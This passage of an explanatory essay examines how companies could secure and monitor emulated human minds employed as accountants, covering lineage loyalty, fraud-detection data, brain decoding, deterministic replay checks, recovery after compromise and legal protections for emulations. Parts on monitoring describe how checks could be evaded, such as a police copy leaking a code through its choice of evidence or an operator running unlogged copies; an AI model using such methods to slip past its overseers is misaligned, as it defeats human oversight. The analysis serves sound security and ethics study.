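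The argument requires people who would accept deletion, and Shulman thinks they exist. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that someone would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death for their country.

Members of a superorganism would have little reason to steal from it, because they would all want the same things. Shulman expects them to be able to coordinate even without laws. For example, a superorganism that had developed a very productive worker could limit how many copies it made, to avoid driving down its own wages, without a court to enforce the limit.

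Hanson disputes most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observes that evolution and human organisations have achieved strong loyalty at small scales, in a single body or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. This suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Values may not sit in a separate part of the mind that an operator can hold constant while the rest changes. As copies adapted to different jobs, their values would probably change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. People can also coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

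He also objects to replacing workers with fresh copies of a single version. One copy might become very good at tax and another at detecting fraud, but there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A company that kept returning to one version would have to choose the copy that was best on average, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist, and would lose many of the specialists' innovations.

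Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computing time. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, so extending those rights within a lineage would cost little more. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he thinks coordinating through shared values would still take effort.

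Neither side has evidence from emulations. Hanson's examples from biology and business make his doubts about very large groups persuasive, but a company may need only 50 loyal copies, about the scale at which he expects shared values to work. He prefers contracts, but a contract cannot easily deter a copy that will end that night unless its whole lineage is liable for a theft. Hanson expects such liability in *The Age of Em*.

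Shulman's proposal deals well with selfishness but badly with deception. A member who would never steal for itself might release $50 million if someone convinced it that the group's survival depended on the payment, and every other member would be vulnerable to the same argument. The specialisation Hanson defends would make the copies harder to keep loyal, but it might lower β, since a fraud specialist could see through a lie that fooled a tax specialist.

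### Favouritism within a lineage

Hanson worries about copies who are too loyal to each other. In *The Age of Em*, emulations trust their lineage more than people today trust their families or even their identical twins, and lineages discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other. Hanson expects favouritism within lineages to be a bigger problem than family favouritism is today, and thinks emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. He also expects it to make experts less reliable, since they might recommend a relative's work or excuse a relative's mistake.

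An auditor from the accountant's own lineage would therefore be a poor choice, because the auditor would probably miss the same tricks and might not report a theft even after noticing it. The company could forbid members of one lineage from auditing, promoting or investigating each other, as many employers do with married couples.

Such a rule would be hard to follow if one lineage were so successful that it supplied nearly all the qualified accountants. The company would have to choose between an auditor from the same lineage, who might protect the accountant, and one from another lineage, who would be less able to recognise a fraud. It could avoid this choice by paying to train accountants from a second lineage, even if they were slightly less productive. In Hanson's competitive economy, companies would have little reason to do so until after a theft.

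## Monitoring for compromise and recovering from it

An auditor who is willing to report a theft still has to notice it. An operator could watch an emulated accountant far more closely than any employer can watch a human, but it would struggle to interpret most of what it recorded. The table lists what the operator could watch, and its entries are based on argument.

| What the operator watches | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
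|---|---|---|
| Staff actions | A technician alone with the backup drives at midnight | A supervisor who asks for something improper in a normal meeting |
| Access logs | A second copy of the accountant that nobody approved | Misuse by someone whose job requires the access |
| Messages to and from the emulation | The words of the fake finance director | A secret hidden in ordinary conversation |
| Behaviour | Sudden approvals for a new supplier | A change that takes years |
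| Internal activity | Edits to the stored mind | The meaning of most of the activity |

Emulations might keep some of these records for their own protection. Hanson expects them to save recordings of what they see and hear, and to want reliable histories of when someone copied them.

### How long thefts go unnoticed

The best evidence on detection comes from ordinary workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, but 5 per cent ran for more than five years. The survey leaves out undetected frauds, so the true figures are probably worse.

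Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. Surveillance and automated monitoring of transactions each uncovered 5 per cent or less, but the frauds they caught had typically lasted only six or seven months. That may be because monitoring suits the kinds of fraud that are easy to spot early.

An emulated accountant who worked mostly with copies from the same lineage would have fewer independent colleagues who might report a theft, so the company should give customers, suppliers and other emulations a way to report suspicions to someone outside the lineage. In cases studied by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, organisations with a formal reporting channel typically detected fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The company would also need faster reviews,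 because an accountant running at five times human speed could fit 12 months of fraud into about ten weeks.

Closer monitoring produces more false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million actions a day, ten of which belong to a theft, and its software catches all ten but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. Staff would have about 1,000 false alarms to check each day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 21 people working full-time. To reduce this work to under two hours a day, the software would have to flag only one harmless action in 100,000.

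Questioning the people who triggered the alarms would resolve few of them. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* cites research in which people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

### What brain decoding can read

An operator might hope to read the accountant's thoughts directly. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from brain decoding, in which software learns to recognise words or images from recordings of living brains.

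Attempted speech is the easiest to read from brain activity. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, uses electrodes in his brain to talk to his family and colleagues. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that he communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute.

Silent speech is harder to decode. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked people with similar implants to imagine saying sentences shown on a screen. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the software got between 26 and 54 per cent of the words wrong. It could also partly decode the numbers in people's heads as they counted coloured shapes, although nobody had told them to count in words. But when participants thought freely about something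 like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish.

Recordings from outside the skull reveal less. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that used magnetic scans to reconstruct memorised sentences as volunteers typed them, with 29 per cent of characters wrong. With electrodes on the scalp, the error rate was 65 per cent, according to CHIP.pl's *Mózg stał się klawiaturą. Czy rewolucja już puka do drzwi?* (2026). Those volunteers were moving their fingers, whereas *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of one man imagining the digits zero to nine 12,000 times. Software identified 22.6 per cent of the digits in a test set, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

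Fluent output can also mislead. The typing system used a language model to correct errors, and CHIP.pl reports that the system sometimes produced the right sentence even when the volunteer had mistyped it. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) warns that some apparent successes with scalp recordings may partly reflect the language model's predictions. An investigator who used such software on the accountant might read a plausible confession that the accountant never had in mind.

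Software can also reconstruct pictures that people are looking at. According to УНІАН's *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки*, a Ukrainian news report, one system needs only an hour of brain scans from a new person, but it reconstructed a cake as three sandwiches and a dog as a goat. An operator would gain little from this ability, because it already knows what the accountant sees.

An emulation's operator would have noise-free recordings of every neuron, but would still have to learn which patterns go with which thoughts. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) argues that nobody can collect brain recordings matched to a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Jain instead trained a decoder on silent reading, and it kept improving as the data grew, up to about 240,000 word presentations. An operator could collect far more by having copies of the accountant read or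 imagine sentences for thousands of hours, so deliberate inner speech, such as silently rehearsing a password, would probably become readable.

For spontaneous thoughts, the operator could interrupt a copy, ask what it had just been thinking, then restart it from before the question and try again at another moment. This would give the decoder many labelled examples, but the labels would be accurate only if the copy answered honestly, and a disloyal copy has reason to lie.

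Intentions are even harder to detect. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* explains that researchers have no direct physiological sign of deception and must rely on indirect signs, which reflect broader emotional and mental processes. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* examined lies about plans such as getting married or going to a concert, but lies about a plan to steal $50 million might look quite different.

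### Replaying the accountant's day

An operator does not have to understand a mind to find out whether someone has edited it. If an emulation runs on exactly repeatable software, the same starting state and the same inputs will always give the same result. The operator could use this to check five minutes of the accountant's morning:

1. At nine o'clock, the machine saves the accountant's state, calculates its fingerprint and signs it.
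2. For the next five minutes, the machine records every input and the exact step at which it arrived, along with any random numbers the software uses.
3. At five past nine, the machine saves and signs the state again.
4. Later, a checker restarts the nine o'clock state on a separate machine and feeds it the recorded inputs at the same steps.
5. The checker compares the new copy's messages and final fingerprint with the signed record. Any difference means that something other than the recorded inputs changed the accountant, or that a machine made an error.

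Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues built a system like this for ordinary software in *Accountable Virtual Machines* and tested it on the video game *Counter-Strike*. They downloaded 26 cheats from the internet, and the check could detect all of them without knowing how they worked. A clever programmer could have rebuilt 22 of them to avoid detection, for example by feeding the game fake mouse movements from outside. The other four, such as unlimited ammunition, would fail the check however they were built, because no run of the unmodified game could produce the same shots. Recording slowed the game by 13 per cent.

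Their log also makes tampering visible. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. Each outgoing message carries a signed fingerprint of the log so far. If the accountant's messages to the bank carried one too, the operator could not rewrite the morning's log without contradicting a record the bank already held.

**The cost of checking.** Replaying everything would double the running cost, so an operator might check a random sample. If it replays 5 per cent of intervals, it has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single alteration. It does not get another chance in the next interval, because that replay starts from the altered state and matches perfectly. An attacker who makes 20 alterations in different intervals takes a much bigger risk. The chance of catching at least one is

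1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The table uses the early running cost of $40,000 an hour.

| Share of intervals replayed | Chance of catching one alteration | Chance of catching at least one of 20 | Extra cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | $400 |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | $2,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | $8,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $40,000 |

These figures assume that the attacker cannot predict which intervals the checker will choose. Someone outside the company should therefore pick them at random after the work is done. One careful edit would probably still escape a 5 per cent sample, so the operator should also replay every interval in which an engineer had access to the stored mind.

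Rerunning a simulation may not repeat it exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum can change the result. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) identifies this effect as the main reason its brain-circuit simulations differed slightly from a reference version.

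A tiny numerical difference can decide whether a neuron fires, which then affects other neurons. Engineers could avoid false mismatches by using identical chips and software and fixing the order of every sum. The documentation for the brain simulator NEST guarantees identical results from the same random seed only if the compiler and code library are also the same. *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome* (2026) ran one small network of simulated neurons on several processors. Two simple processors gave the same answer for every test sample. An H100 changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of the answers, and made the same changes each time.

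Nobody has shown that exact replay works for anything as large as an emulation. Haeberlen and colleagues' prototype could handle only one processor core per virtual machine, and an early emulation would need 20,000 chips. Exact replay would be impossible on analogue chips, which some engineers use to imitate neurons. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) found in experiments on one such chip that small voltage differences could grow into large differences in when neurons fired.

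Brain modellers usually use a looser test. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) compares two simulations by statistics such as how often their neurons fire. This is reasonable for checking new software, but an intruder's edit might barely affect those statistics. The edit that reversed a simulated fly's response to an odour weakened fewer than one connection in a thousand.

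**The replay check does not detect persuasion.** If someone posing as the finance director talks the accountant into a payment, the replayed copy will hear the same words and make the same payment. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that, for software, the check accepts as correct any behaviour that suitable inputs could cause. It also misses flaws in the approved program, since the replay repeats them.

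The recorded inputs are still useful, because they contain everything the impostor said. The check could also expose some impostors if the real director's computer signed every message. It could not expose a faked view of the office, because no outsider signs what the accountant sees.

A replay runs the accountant's mind a second time. If the operator replayed 5 per cent of each 12-hour day, a copy would relive 36 minutes of it without knowing. Most of this would be dull, but the sample might include the moment when a criminal threatened the accountant's family. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact repeat adds any experience. A cautious operator could replay frightening intervals only when it had a specific reason to suspect an edit.

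The checker also needs the accountant's saved state, so an outside checker should run the replay inside a protected processor that outputs only "match" or "mismatch".

### Recovering after a compromise

Suppose a replay fails, or the bank reports a missing $50 million. The company would need to do the following, in this order:

1. **Isolate.** Stop all payments, disconnect the accountant and pause every copy that might be affected. Suspend the access of any staff who could have been involved, and warn the bank by a route that does not depend on the accountant or the company's network.
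2. **Preserve evidence.** Save the paused accountant in encrypted form and send copies of the logs to an outside investigator. Dunlap, King and colleagues (2002), in *ReVirt*, found ordinary computer logs too incomplete to reconstruct many attacks, and recorded enough to replay the whole machine instead.
3. **Find the last trustworthy state.** For an edit, replay the intervals until the earliest mismatch appears, and take the state saved just before it. For a deception, search the messages for the attacker's first contact, which may have come months before the theft.
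4. **Decide which copies share the problem.** Trace when each copy split from the others and what it has experienced since.
5. **Replace keys.** Change every password and key that the accountant had memorised or that the attacker could have reached.
6. **Restore.** Close the route that the attacker used, start one copy from the trustworthy state, test it, and only then start others.

Restoring a backup before replacing the keys would let the attacker back in, and deleting the compromised copy too early would destroy the best witness. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help courts establish what someone knew and intended. For example, an investigator could restart the accountant from the day before the theft and ask whether they already planned to send the money. The copy could lie, but it would not know about the theft.

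The third step depends on old saved states. An operator that kept backups for only three months would often have none from before the crime, because the typical fraud lasts 12 months. Keeping one state from each of the past 12 months would take 48 petabytes, or about 1,600 drives, all of which the operator would have to guard.

The table shows how the fourth and sixth steps depend on what happened. Its entries are inferences, because nobody has restored a compromised emulation.

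| What happened | Which copies have the problem | What restoring an earlier state achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the accountant | All copies made from the edited one | Removes the edit |
| Someone deceived the accountant | Copies made afterwards share the false belief, and earlier ones may fall for the same lie | Removes the belief, along with any memory of the attack |
| The accountant chose to steal | Possibly the whole lineage | Little, if the earlier state has the same motives |
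| Someone stole a saved state | All copies are easier to deceive, because the thief can rehearse | Nothing |

The company cannot recall a stolen copy, because the thief can duplicate the file and keep it offline. If the thief accepts a ransom and promises to delete the file, the company cannot check that they did. If the file is still encrypted, destroying enough shares of its key will make it useless. Otherwise, the company can only make the copy less useful by changing passwords and payment procedures and warning the accountant's friends about impostors. It may also have to give the accountant's authority to someone from another lineage, because the thief can use the stolen copy to practise manipulating the original for as long as the original's character stays much the same.

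Restoring an old state also restores the weakness the attacker used. If the company restored the accountant to the moment before the fraud and the attacker repeated every input exactly, the accountant would send the money again. A real attacker could not match every detail, but a convincing lie might work again without an exact match.

The company should therefore tell the restored accountant what happened and change the rule that let one call release the money. Instead of restoring the accountant, it might keep the deceived one, once investigators had explained the trick. A person who remembers being cheated may be harder to cheat in the same way, and would not lose months of their life. Keeping the accountant would be unwise if the attacker had edited them, because an explanation does not undo an edit.

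### Who watches the monitors

The people who run the monitoring could misuse it or hide their own crimes. ACFE's figures suggest that authority helps people conceal fraud. Frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Executives may choose crimes that are harder to detect, but they can also overrule the people who might catch them.

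Monitoring also exposes private matters to the staff who do it. Someone who searches the accountant's memories for signs of theft will come across illnesses, love affairs and opinions of the boss. Hanson's short-lived police copies, which report only the violations they find, could do the search instead.

The idea depends heavily on what the police copy can report. If it can say only "violation" or "no violation", nobody can tell whether it made a mistake or accused an innocent person out of spite. If it can point to one of a million log entries as evidence, a second police copy can check that entry. But a dishonest copy could use its choice of entry to smuggle out a six-digit code, as a dishonest auditor could with a series of yes-or-no answers. The company could reduce this risk by sending the report first to the second copy, which would release it only if the entry showed a violation.

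Police copies, like auditors, should come from a different lineage than the accountant. Someone also has to define what counts as a violation, and a dishonest operator could include joining a union. The company could measure how much the police copies miss by planting fake violations in the logs and counting how many they report. It would have to hide the list of fakes from the people who run the monitoring.

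The operator could also deceive the police copies, because it controls what they see and could show them a clean log while robbing its customers. Police copies employed by an insurer or a regulator would be harder to fool if they ran on that organisation's own computers and compared the log with the signed fingerprints that banks and customers had received. Even then, they could detect only changes to what the operator had recorded. If the operator ran a second copy of the accountant on unrecorded machines, there would be no log to check, and an outsider might have to detect the copy by the electricity its 20,000 chips use.

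## Limiting what the operator may do to the emulated person

A company that used every available defence against its emulated accountant would tempt copies of the accountant with fake bribes, record everything that happened in their brains, keep them on a network they could not leave and end any copy that had learned a secret. None of these measures would protect the accountant from the company, which could do more harm than most criminals.

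Philosophers and economists have proposed ways to limit the operator's power, but nobody can test them on an emulation yet. The existing evidence concerns slavery, child protection and the privacy of living people.

### Deception, confinement and destruction

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure Emma is safe to sell, the company lets her believe she has escaped and gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. The testing adds up to about ten billion years of experience across all her copies.

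The paper identifies ten wrongs that a company could easily commit in this way. The table covers the three that conflict most directly with the accountant's security arrangements. The last column is an inference from the paper's arguments.

| Wrong | Objection | Defences it would forbid or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The lies are constant, and mostly not for Emma's benefit | Forbids secret loyalty tests and fake frauds that the accountant never agreed to; restricts the rest |
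| Confinement | Imprisoning an innocent person is wrong, however much freedom they have inside | Forbids holding an accountant who wants to leave; restricts sealed machines and narrow network connections |
| Destruction | Deleting a copy kills a person who threatens nobody | Forbids ending copies after a test, an audit or a day's work against their will; restricts replacing the accountant with an older saved state |

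Bradley and Saad reject self-defence as a justification for the deletions, because many of the deleted copies threaten no one and the company created whatever danger the others pose. The same argument works for the accountant, since a copy that has read a list of bank details is a risk only because the company showed it the list.

They also doubt that Emma's consent could justify her treatment. Consent has to be informed, but the tests only work if the company deceives her, and the company also shapes the mind that is supposed to consent. This objection is weaker for the accountant, who was an independent adult before the scan and could have read and accepted the company's testing policy then. Police officers similarly work for forces that warn them to expect undercover tests. There would also be far less deception, since trying 300 lies on copies takes about 70 hours of experience rather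 than ten billion years.

Still, nobody can know before a scan what being an emulation is like, so the accountant should be able to withdraw consent afterwards. The company could then refuse to let them handle money, but it should not keep testing them.

These concerns hold even if one doubts that a computer can be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, ten billion years of testing would mean an expected 100 million years of mistreating someone.

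### Owning the machine you run on

Anders Sandberg's 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation proposes giving emulated people strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". His reason is that anyone with access to the system could erase, change or secretly copy the people running on it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes both the proposal and the reason.

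Early emulations could not afford to own their hardware. If each chip cost $25,000, an emulated accountant that ran on 20,000 of them would need $500 million to buy them. A legal right to a certain amount of running time, on whatever machines were available, would be more practical. Ownership could also make theft harder to investigate if it let a dishonest accountant lock everyone else out of the hardware. Home ownership is limited in a similar way, since police with a warrant can search a home.

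Sandberg has also said, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that people would have a duty to care for emulations left brain-damaged by failed scans. An operator that found a fault in the accountant's learning rules might therefore have to support the faulty copy instead of deleting it. A Gizmodo report on a talk by Sandberg raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to run at human speed so that they can take part in ordinary society. Such a right would also stop an operator from pausing the accountant mid-conversation to prepare a more convincing lie.

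McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Sixteen at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be genuine revival. McKenzie and colleagues also raise the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not act in your interests, which they note may be more worrying for people who believe the emulation would really be them. Someone preserved today also can't choose the operator, which may not exist for decades.

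### One protector or several

Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of extreme vulnerability. You are extremely vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to refuse. The accountant's need for running time fits this definition exactly. An emulation therefore becomes less vulnerable if it has more independent suppliers, or if its supplier has less freedom to refuse.

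To show why this calls for good institutions, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. If a man called Balthasar accepts, he will receive a remote control that can change the child's personality or kill the child. Balthasar could accept with a clear conscience in a world where everyone acted justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether he could do so depends on what would stop him and other people from abusing the power.

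A government regulator could limit what the operator does, but regulators are ordinary people too and may not protect emulations well. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of mandatory abuse reporting or child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether ethics boards for medical research protect anyone. Voters could in theory correct a bad regulator, but few would study how well it looked after emulations.

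Chomanski therefore prefers competition. Emulations would earn money and pay private agencies to protect them, and could switch agencies if one did a bad job. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, perhaps by monitoring electricity use, because each would be a potential customer. Countries could also compete for emulated citizens, who would pay taxes in return for protection.

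The evidence from child protection shows that public authorities can fail, but not that private agencies would do better. The proposal also assumes that emulations can earn money, contact an agency and leave. A dishonest operator could prevent all three. It could also impersonate the agency and assure the accountant that everything was fine. If the accountant managed to move, the operator could keep a copy, who would be no better off than before.

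An agency would therefore have to be involved before the emulation first ran, for example by holding part of the key to its saved states. Chomanski suggests in a footnote that people could sign up with an agency before their scan, if the emulation would be the same person as the person scanned.

### When competition rewards abuse

Chomanski admits in another footnote that countries might compete to attract research by narrowing their definition of abuse, and offers no solution. The outcome would depend on who chose the country where the emulations ran, since emulations would favour places that protected them, but operators might favour places that let them cut costs.

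*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why those savings could be large. A company can replace a deleted mind immediately, so it would be under pressure to delete any mind that was not making the best use of its hardware. Suppose the accountant works for 12 hours and then rests for 12. At early prices, the computing costs $960,000 a day. Starting a fresh copy each morning and deleting it each evening gets the same work done for $480,000. A country that banned such deletions would double the computing bill of every company that relied on them.

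Each company could also argue that if it behaved well, a less ethical rival would win. Bradley and Saad point out that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it adds to the pressure on the others. They suggest taxing mistreatment. A tax of $480,000 on each daily deletion would cancel the saving, but only in countries that charged it. A large country could also refuse to buy work from companies that mistreated emulations anywhere, though it would need inspectors abroad to enforce this.

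Competition is therefore useful against a lazy or corrupt protector, but it also needs a minimum standard that operators cannot escape by moving.

### Would most emulations be slaves?

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argues that the law would not protect them, because people have little sympathy for anything that isn't human. Whoever made the first copies would therefore decide whose brain to use and what conditions the emulations woke up in. He predicts that we would treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Emulations of docile people would be the most profitable to own, because owners would not have to spend money on frightening them. Caplan considers this a great outcome because he doesn't think emulations would be conscious, but his prediction is a warning for anyone less sure of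 that.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery* that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016) objects in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of Hanson's historical claims are wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states.

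Hanson's argument about the type of work is stronger. Threats of pain can make people pick cotton faster because an overseer can easily see how much they have picked. Complex jobs depend on initiative and care, and resentful workers can sabotage them. An accountant secretly trying to ruin the company, for example, would be a very poor investment. Owners of skilled slaves therefore often gave them more freedom and let them keep some of their earnings.

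Supervision may also be difficult. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that if a human owner checked on typical emulations once a day, they would experience three or four years between visits. The owner could use AI or other emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that nobody would volunteer for a destructive scan without expecting decent treatment. But a promise to a volunteer would not stop a thief, or a later owner who ignored it. Hanson also accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

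The two economists also disagree about profit. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a minimum wage for emulations could encourage slavery. If an emulation cost $10 a year to run and a free one earned $100, many people would be tempted to run slaves on hidden computers. Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall until enslaving an emulation would bring little profit.

A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose competition forces employers to pay free emulations the full value of their work, which is w times the cost of their hardware. A slave produces a fraction f as much, and guarding the slave adds 10 per cent to the hardware cost. Slavery is then profitable when

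f × w > 1.1.

| Free wage compared with hardware cost | How productive a slave must be, compared with a free worker |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | More than 100% |
| 2 times | More than 55% |
| 4 times (roughly Hanson's upper limit for almost all wages) | More than 28% |
| 10 times (the $100 wage) | More than 11% |

Hanson is therefore right if wages are very close to costs, but if wages were four times costs, even a sullen and inefficient slave would be profitable. Early emulations would cost too much to run for anyone to enslave them for their labour. If running costs fell a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, while professionals still cost $200, a slave more than 22 per cent as productive as a free worker would be profitable. The danger would be greatest after computing became cheap but before competition from emulations or AI pushed wages down.

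Low wages would also make it harder for emulations to pay for protection. An emulation that earned 1.1 times its hardware cost would have very little left to pay one of Chomanski's agencies. Hanson's remedy would therefore weaken the worker's defences as well as the slave owner's motive.

### What existing law covers

No court has ruled on the legal status of an emulation. Existing law would probably treat a saved state as data, which a company could own, copy and delete within the limits of contract and privacy law. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 made it harder to argue that an emulation is a person by passing laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. An operator's lawyers would cite these laws, although neither mentions emulated people and a judge might decide that a copied human mind is not artificial intelligence.

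The donor might have no claim to the scan as property either. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells his doctors had removed and used to develop a commercial product. He could sue them only for hiding their plans from him.

Newer laws protect data about the brain, but they are written for people with living brains. California's privacy law has explicitly covered neural data since January 2025, and Connecticut's since July 2026. Both define neural data as information from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system. They could cover recordings of the accountant's brain from before the scan, but probably not the wiring map, which shows the structure of dead tissue. They probably wouldn't cover the emulation's simulated activity either, because California's law gives rights only to human residents. The European Union's main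 data protection law does not cover the dead, although member countries can add their own rules. A donor could therefore lose these rights just before the operator created the file that most needed protection.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information taken from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete its recordings of a former senator's brain. A right to have brain data deleted would need careful limits for an emulation, because anyone who could exercise it on the accountant's behalf could kill them. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for protecting mental privacy.

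For now, a donor's best legal protection would probably be a contract signed before the scan, with a living trustee or an organisation to enforce it, since the emulation probably could not sue.

Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Lawmakers could adopt this principle without automatically giving every copy every human right. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that current human norms will not always suit digital minds. For example, someone could win an election by copying themselves. Their earlier paper suggests that the copies could share the original's vote, and that people who could reproduce very quickly might have to set money aside to support their offspring. A similar rule for copying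 emulations would make it more expensive to create people for an hour's work.

### Safeguards that help both sides, and choices between them

Some safeguards would protect both the company and the accountant:

- **Outside key-holders who must approve every copy.** They make theft harder, and they make it harder for the company to run secret copies.
- **Logs that outsiders can check.** The company can use them to find an intruder, and the accountant's trustee can use them to find out what the company did.
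- **An independent advocate who talks to the accountant regularly.** The accountant can report abuse, and the company may learn about a grievance or a blackmail attempt before it leads to a theft.
- **A right to stop work and retire at a slower speed.** A retired copy running at a hundredth of human speed would cost about $400 an hour at early prices, or $3,500 a year after a thousandfold fall. The company would have fewer resentful workers, and the accountant would not have to choose between working and dying.

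Other measures help one side at the other's expense. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same treatment of non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Most people accept cameras at work, spot checks and confidentiality agreements, but they would not let an employer read their thoughts or kill colleagues who knew too much. By that standard, the company would have to give up some security in at least four cases:

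- **Secret tests.** If the accountant has to agree to tests beforehand, the company loses the ones that nobody suspects.
- **Reading thoughts.** Replay checks for edits could continue, but searching for disloyal plans means reading private thoughts, so the company should need the accountant's agreement or something like a warrant.
- **Ending copies that know secrets.** If a copy changes its mind about ending, the company has to let it live, and then has to protect the secret for as long as the copy remembers it.
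- **Leaving.** An accountant who is free to move to another operator will take the company's secrets along, as human employees do when they change jobs.
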